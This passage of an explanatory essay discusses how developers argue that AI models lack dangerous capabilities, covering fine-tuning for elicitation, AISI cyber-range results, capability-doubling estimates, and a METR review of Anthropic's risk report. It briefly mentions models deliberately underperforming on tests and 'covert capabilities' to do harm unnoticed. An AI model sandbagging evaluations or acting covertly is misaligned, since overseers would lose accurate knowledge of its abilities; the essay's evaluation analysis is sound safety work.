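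Fine-tuning the language model improved results on harmless visual tasks. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, it helped where optimised prompts barely did, and it made Zhang's model much better at matching parts of objects. An evaluator who had only tried prompts would have badly underestimated what those models could do after some training.

For a rule-out, it hardly matters whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught a new one, because the result is just as dangerous if attackers can fine-tune the model in the same way. If they can only use the model through a website, a test on a fine-tuned version may overstate the risk.

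A model might also underperform on purpose, which is another reason to fine-tune it on the test tasks instead of relying on its answers to prompts.

### How quickly a rule-out expires

An inability argument applies to one model for a limited time. Even if the model's weights stay the same, its users may find better prompts and build better tools. The developer's next model needs a new argument.

In one year, models have beaten two tests built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The tests are *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step range called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and took five months to design,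 build and secure.

In December, AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The costs and times in the table come from a news report, Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time (hours) | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 | $429 |
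| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 | $168 |

A developer that had ruled out this capability because of Sol's failures would have been wrong about the next models. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The passes are therefore weaker evidence that these models could break into a well-defended company, and no evidence that a member of the public could do it with the released version. Favourable conditions are useful for ruling a capability out, because a model that fails with help is less likely to succeed without it. If Sol had the same head start, its failures are stronger evidence that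 it lacks the capability than failures in a realistic test would be.

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still have a small chance of success. Suppose a model breaks into a network on 5% of attempts. It has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of failing ten attempts in a row and looking incapable. An attacker who makes 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success, unless the failed attempts alert the defenders. At a few hundred dollars per attempt, many attackers could afford that.

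Failing a different hard test wouldn't have justified ruling out dangerous capabilities in GPT-6 Astra either. Astra, like Sol before it, solved none of the challenges in Elite, Irregular's hardest category. Yet Astra went on to solve Zero Energy every time it finished a run. A model can evidently break into a fairly secure simulated network without having what the Elite challenges require.

Partial results give some warning that a rule-out will soon stop holding. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Someone who recorded only whether a model finished would have seen no progress before the first success.

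Researchers can also estimate how long a margin will last. AISI measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for the security tasks that the model can do with a given reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this horizon doubled every eight months, and cut its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. If a harmful task would take an expert four times as long as the longest task a developer's best model can do reliably, the margin is two doublings, which would last 16 months on the older estimate and a little over nine on the newer one. Later models have outpaced even the newer estimate.

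The calculation assumes steady progress and a known task length, but neither is certain. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI, even over a few months. A developer that tests its models twice a year would need a margin large enough to cover all the time between tests.

### When limited capability is the main reason for low risk

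Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The first step in the argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", broadly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Anthropic lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and could change suddenly in larger models.

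METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this part of the report in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

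The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR has since received. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

If the reviewers are right, Anthropic's conclusion was probably true in July, but the premise that supported it gets weaker with each more capable model. The other possible reasons for low risk would have to get stronger at least as fast, and the reviewers didn't think they could support the conclusion yet. In May, METR (2026) raised a related complaint about a different risk, finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is inadequate, but outsiders then have little reason to rely on it when the next model arrives.

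### False rule-outs and false alarms

How strong a rule-out needs to be depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A false rule-out lets people use a dangerous model without safeguards, while a false alarm puts unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model, which can block biologists and security researchers from legitimate work. In his reply, Amodei lists Anthropic's biological safeguards among the measures that were "very costly to us commercially".

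Let p be the probability, after testing, that the model has the capability. Let L be the expected loss if it does and the developer adds no safeguards, and c the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards fully prevent the loss, they are worth having when

pL > c, or p > c/L.

When a model failed the invented probe, which had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, the probability that it had the capability fell from 20% to about 2%. If the loss would be ten times the cost of the safeguards, the developer should add them when that probability is above 10%, so it can do without them after a fail. If the loss would be 100 times the cost, the threshold is 1%, and the developer should keep the safeguards even after a fail.

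If the model also failed a second probe of the same quality, and the two probes made their mistakes independently, the probability would fall to about 0.2%, which is below both cut-offs. Two tests that use the same weak prompts will tend to miss the same capable models, so the second failure adds very little evidence. A developer with money for one more test would often do better to change the elicitation than to add more questions of the same kind.

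The loss also depends on whether the developer can correct its mistake. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model if it notices new evidence in time. Once a company has published the weights, others can copy and redistribute them, as Goemans and colleagues point out, so the company can't undo a false rule-out even if a later test exposes it. The same test result can so be good enough for releasing a model through a website but not for releasing its weights.
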